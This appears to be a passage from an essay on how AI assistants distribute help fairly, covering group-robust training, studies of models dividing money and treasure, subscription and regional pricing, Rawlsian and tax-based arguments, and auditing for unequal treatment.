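Developers can't usually pick a finished model from a list like this, so they have to change the training. The standard method is group distributionally robust optimisation, which gives each group a weight and raises the weight of the group doing worse. In version A, the fluent writers fall 10 points short of a perfect score and the learners fall 50 short. Starting from equal weights, the developer might multiply each weight by e^(0.02 × shortfall), which is 1.22 for the fluent writers and 2.72 for the learners. After rescaling, the learners account for 69 percent of what the model trains on. If their scores don't improve, another round raises this to 83 percent. The weights stop changing once the shortfalls are equal, but if a group can't catch up, its weight keeps growing, which pushes the model towards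 maximin.

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, who published the best-known version in 2020, found that the method made little difference to large models that fitted all their training examples perfectly, because no group then had a shortfall to correct. When they also limited how closely the models fitted the examples, accuracy for the worst-served group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied a max-min objective to human preferences and reported that minority groups preferred the model's answers over 33 percent more often, with no loss for the majority.

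A developer who corrects for one group can overshoot, as Fang and colleagues did in 2025 with one of their two models. The developer therefore has to measure the result for every group afterwards.

The worst-served group is also not necessarily the worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues' groups differed in their preferences, such as whether they wanted concise answers. A rich collector with unusual tastes may be harder to please than a poor tenant with ordinary ones, and a max-min objective would then favour the collector. A group's score can also be low because its questions are hard for every model. If no existing model can score above 55 on them, the method will keep raising that group's weight and lowering the others'. Measuring each group's shortfall from the best score that any model has achieved for it would largely avoid this.

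Developers also need to know which group each training example belongs to. They can get this from volunteers who describe themselves. The trained model can then serve learners better without identifying any of them, which is an advantage over applying a principle in conversation.

### How models already divide things

Models acquire some distributive tendencies even if nobody trains them to follow a principle. Two 2026 studies tested these tendencies by asking models to divide something or judge a share.

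In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions that 150 people had already answered. In a typical question, the model was one of four pirates who had found ten objects. The whole treasure was worth $236 to it, and it received a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to it. With four pirates, a share is proportional if it is worth at least a quarter of the total, here $59, so this share qualifies. Envy-freeness, a stricter standard, requires that no pirate would prefer another's pile.

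People and models both preferred envy-free divisions to merely proportional ones, and proportional ones to those that met looser standards. But most models were far less willing than people to accept the lower standards. When they could see everyone's piles, people accepted 86 percent of shares that met the proportional standard or a looser one, compared with 19 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 14 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Two smaller models accepted about 70 percent.

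Some questions let participants swap piles with another pirate. Models made over 80 percent of the swaps that would benefit both sides, and people made fewer than half. Most models never gave up value to help another pirate, while a substantial share of people did.

The experiment doesn't show that these models are egalitarian. No pirate was poorer, needier or more deserving than another, so we can't tell from it whether a model would give priority to the worse off. The models were also judging their own shares, whereas an assistant that divides help between Ana and Ben has no share of its own. More usefully, the experiment found that models asked whether a share was acceptable mostly compared it with a fair share, while models asked whether they would swap mostly considered their own gain. A developer who asks a model to ration help may therefore choose a principle by accident through the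 wording of her request.

Han and colleagues also trained two models on the human answers. One improved on some questions, mainly by copying the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate on questions about swaps. The first result is to be expected, because if three people in four accept a share, a model that always accepts it agrees with 75 percent of them. A model that accepted it at random three times in four would agree with only about 63 percent. Rewarding agreement with individual people therefore teaches a model the majority's view and hides the disagreement, much as average reward can hide a badly served minority.

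In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), fourteen models divided $10,000 among two, four or five people who needed money for rent, medical care or education. Lukk varied the people's names, to suggest race and gender, and the reasons they gave for needing help.

When the requests were identical except for names that suggested different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When each person also had a different story, which made the comparison less obvious, it did so only 2 percent of the time, and the average gap between White claimants and each of the other groups grew from $36 to $121. The models may have detected that the first version was a test of bias, or they may have treated equal cases equally. The latter would be right, but it doesn't explain why names made more difference once the stories varied.

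The claimants' reasons for needing help mattered far more. In one set of requests for help with rent, the tenant had lost a job after months of weak sales, had quit in the hope of finding better work, or had been fired for missing shifts because of drinking. Across all the requests, people whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had made a risky choice, who in turn received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as alcoholism. Mentioning treatment or some other attempt to recover added $795.

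None of the three main principles justifies giving the drinker less merely because he is to blame. A prioritarian would look at how badly off he is, and he faces the same eviction as the others. Cohen's version of egalitarianism comes closest to what the models did, since it recognises claims only for disadvantages that don't reflect a person's own choices, though Cohen might not count addiction as a choice. A utilitarian could defend part of the pattern by arguing that rent money does more lasting good for someone in treatment. Lukk compares the results with surveys about who deserves welfare, and warns that matching those judgements is not obviously desirable.

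Nobody has shown that models ration effort this way in ordinary conversations. If they do, a tenant who admits that falling behind on rent was her own fault could get less help than one who blames her employer, and a developer who tests only for racial bias would miss the difference.

### Subscriptions, regional prices and approved users

Pricing is where companies most openly give some people more capability than others. The offers in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) copies up to late November, follow several different rules:

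| Offer | Who can use it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, from July | Eligible paid plans, but not Free or the cheaper Go plan | Ability to pay |
| More concise GPT-6 replies, from October | Free and Go users; on Plus and Pro, only the model that takes over after message limits | Ability to pay |
| GPT-6.1 Terra for software developers | Anyone who pays $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written | Payment for use |
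| GPT-6 Rosalind Research, for biology | Approved organisations and their authorised staff | Trust |
| A classifier that detects images of child abuse | Approved organisations, at no charge | Trust |

None of these offers depends on a customer's income, but allocating access by ability to pay doesn't always harm the worse off. Suppose a million subscribers pay £20 a month for a service that costs £12 to provide. The £8 million left over could support 16 million free users at 50p each. Rawls's difference principle would allow the gap between the two groups if the paid plan funds the free one and no other arrangement would give the free users more. It wouldn't allow a company to weaken the free model just to make the paid one look better. Robert Nozick's theory, as *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* summarises it, would require only that people acquired what they have by just means, so it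 would allow any honest sale.

A single task often costs little. At Terra's prices, reading a 40-page lease of about 27,000 tokens and writing a two-page explanation would cost around three and a half cents. But OpenAI doesn't offer Terra in its ordinary chat product, and companies mostly sell stronger models to the public as monthly plans. A person who needs excellent help twice a year has to subscribe or go without. Utilitarians and prioritarians should both welcome a plan that gives free users a few uses of the best model each month. Users would choose the tasks that matter most to them, and nobody would have to prove hardship.

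Regional prices come closer to following need. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025, it charged 399 rupees a month, about a fifth of the price of Plus there. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same, because a British price would have excluded many Indians and the Indian price would have raised less revenue in a richer country. That motive needn't trouble a utilitarian or a prioritarian, since both judge the price by its effects. But country is a crude measure of need, since a wealthy lawyer in Mumbai qualifies for the Indian price and a cleaner in London doesn't.

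A price based on individual need would require evidence of that need. British broadband companies sell cheaper "social tariffs" to people who receive certain state benefits, so the state has already done the means test and the company only has to confirm the result. An AI company could copy this without having to tell the assistant who was paying less, but it would miss poor people who don't claim benefits. Where no official record exists, the company could accept people's word and check a sample later, which Das mentions as a way to discourage false claims about need.

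Access based on trust has a different purpose, which is to protect people who may never use the model. A stronger biology model could help an attacker as well as a researcher, so the company restricts it. This is compatible with all three principles, but large organisations can prove they are trustworthy more easily. A drug company has lawyers and security staff to fill in the forms, while a small university laboratory in Nairobi may be just as careful and still struggle to show it. A company could help such laboratories apply without lowering its standards, and a prioritarian would have a particular reason to want this if those laboratories work on diseases of the poor.

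### Basic institutions and local decisions

Rawls meant his principles for society's main institutions. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) argues that AI is now part of these institutions, even though Rawls's theory may seem to have little to do with a company's chatbot. Algorithms help to decide who gets parole, welfare, a mortgage or an offer of public housing. They change how these institutions work, so the institutions can't be understood as people and rules alone.

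Gabriel argues that principles of justice apply to such systems because these systems strongly affect people's life chances and help to maintain or undermine "background justice". This is Rawls's term for the conditions that stop many separate, apparently fair transactions from gradually leaving some people too poor to refuse whatever the powerful offer them.

Gabriel argues that if AI is part of a basic institution, the difference principle requires the system to make the worst off as well off as they could be under any alternative design. A system that leaves them worse off than before fails, however efficient it is. If a government had built the Kenyan business adviser into a national programme for poor traders, and the weaker owners were the worst off, their loss of nearly 10 percent would count decisively against it, whatever the stronger owners gained. A utilitarian would weigh that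 loss against those gains.

Gabriel is less certain about AI outside such institutions. A search engine or a chatbot may well have profound effects on people, but it is harder to show that it maintains background justice. He still thinks that companies shouldn't undermine just institutions, and that the public should have a say over any technology with a large enough impact. This suggests that a benefits office that makes claimants apply through an assistant has to meet the stricter standard, while a much looser one is enough when the same model suggests a recipe.

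*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* applies Rawls's principles to every organisation that provides or deploys AI. Because Rawls gives basic liberties priority, the paper rejects mass surveillance and manipulation even when they would benefit the least advantaged. A hidden profile of every user's likely income would be hard to defend on that view, even if the company used it to help poorer users. The paper also reports Sen's objection that Rawls's theory fits badly in a global setting, where no single government controls the institutions. AI assistants with users in many countries usually operate in that setting.

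Elster's studies of what he called local justice start from institutions such as hospitals, draft boards and schools, which each develop their own ways to share out a particular good or burden. Besides the criteria of need, outcome and improvement, Das lists lotteries, queues, quotas, "women and children first" on lifeboats, and the influence that gets former students' children into a university. Local justice therefore differs from theories like utilitarianism, which apply everywhere.

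This approach works well for specialised assistants. One that sorts messages to a clinic can follow medical urgency, because doctors and patients already accept it, and one that tutors a class can spend longest with the pupils who are furthest behind. But a general assistant handles questions about health, schoolwork and holidays in the same hour. It has no established tradition to follow, so its maker would have to decide how a question about homework ranks against one about a rash. Das also reports research in which overall results often fell less when treatment went to those who would improve most than when the most vulnerable came first. That makes the greatest-improvement rule a reasonable default when people haven't agreed on another, although, as with battlefield triage, it can leave those in the worst position without help.

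### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Perhaps companies should provide a good service and leave inequality to governments. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the best-known argument for this kind of division in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). Their argument concerned legal rules, such as the damages that courts award after an accident. If courts made rich defendants pay more than the harm they had caused, people would have less reason to become rich, just as they would under a higher income tax. Rich people would also take excessive precautions. An income tax could transfer the same amount without causing those excessive precautions.

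The argument applies fairly directly to an AI assistant. Suppose a company gives everyone who earns under £20,000 computing time that costs £600 a year to provide. A worker whose pay rises just above the limit loses all of it, so she has a reason to turn down extra shifts. Some recipients would also value the time at only £400, which is £200 less than it costs, because they need other things more, such as shoes. If the government paid the same people £600 in cash, they would still have a reason to turn down shifts, but they would get the full £600 in value.

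This is a strong case against using a company's most expensive resources as a substitute for welfare payments, but a much weaker one against other ways of helping disadvantaged users. A plain explanation costs about the same as an obscure one, so withholding it saves no money that a government could hand out instead. A tax rebate also wouldn't repair the harm to the woman whose assistant left out her right to a hearing, since she wouldn't know what to spend the money on.

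Taxes also respond mainly to income, which doesn't capture many kinds of disadvantage. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico replied to Kaplow and Shavell in 2000 that other policies can use information about disadvantage that the tax system lacks. For example, a man with a decent salary would not look disadvantaged to the tax office, but an assistant may learn that he can't understand a letter that threatens his home, and can explain it to him at once.

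Gabriel adds that some inequalities are easier to prevent than to compensate for. If a lending system demeans people or a tutor teaches poor children to expect less of themselves, money paid later may not restore their self-respect. Kaplow and Shavell's argument is about the efficient way to redistribute income, so it could hold even if Gabriel is right.

The most common reply is that governments may choose not to compensate the losers from a new technology even when they could, and that a user in Lagos has no claim on taxes that a company pays in California. This gives companies some reason to act, but it doesn't show that a particular company would choose better than a legislature, which voters can remove. A company worried about poor countries could also give money to people there. By Kaplow and Shavell's argument, this would be better than giving them free subscriptions that many of them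 couldn't use.

### Knowing, contesting and agreeing

Rawls thought that citizens should be able to know and accept the grounds on which their main institutions operate. Gabriel calls this the publicity condition and draws two conclusions for AI in those institutions. A company's private goals can't justify the system by themselves, and its developers should test it before release and explain in ordinary language how it performs. Unequal treatment would meet this standard more easily at some levels than at others:

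| Level | Can users find out? | Can they contest it? | Have they agreed to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Rarely, unless the assistant tells them | Yes, in the next message, if they notice | Only if they chose the setting |
| Training | Through published rules and outside tests | Not alone, because one model serves everybody | Only in the weak sense that they use the product |
| Price and access | Usually | By complaining, applying again or switching | Yes, if they have a realistic alternative |
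| Public policy | Usually, because laws are public | Through appeals, courts and elections | Indirectly, if they can vote |

A fair rule can be harder to justify if the assistant applies it in secret. Two tenants who compare subscriptions can see that one pays more and gets a better model. But if the assistant gives one of them a shorter answer because of a remark she made last month, neither is likely to find out.

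OpenAI promised in its *Model Spec* (2025) that personalisation would not override any of the document's principles except the weakest. It encouraged, but did not require, businesses that build on its models to do the same. Mowshowitz compared the 2025 and 2026 versions and found the most basic commitments unchanged. People who use the same model through their bank or landlord may therefore lack the promise that OpenAI makes to people who use ChatGPT directly.

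Outsiders can check whether models follow such rules. *SpecEval (2025)* describes an automated audit that extracts statements about behaviour from a company's document, writes prompts to test each one, and has models judge the replies. It argues that a company's model should at least follow the company's rules as judged by another of the company's models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow the Model Spec.

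Tests that judge one reply at a time could easily miss unequal treatment. A brief answer to Alexei and a full answer to a Harvard graduate might each satisfy every rule in the document. An auditor has to compare the replies different users get, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did. Companies could help by making promises specific enough to test this way, for example that a user's schooling will never affect whether the assistant answers a factual question.

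Agreement is harder to obtain than information. Nobody can individually consent to a training objective, because the developer can't train a separate model for each person who objects. Das describes a system in which the people affected by an allocation each build a simple model of their own views, and the models then vote on particular decisions. A company could try something similar with a panel of users when setting priority weights or the level of a floor. It would have to recruit people who struggle with the language and people who can't yet use the assistant, because volunteers from its existing customers would probably include very few of either.
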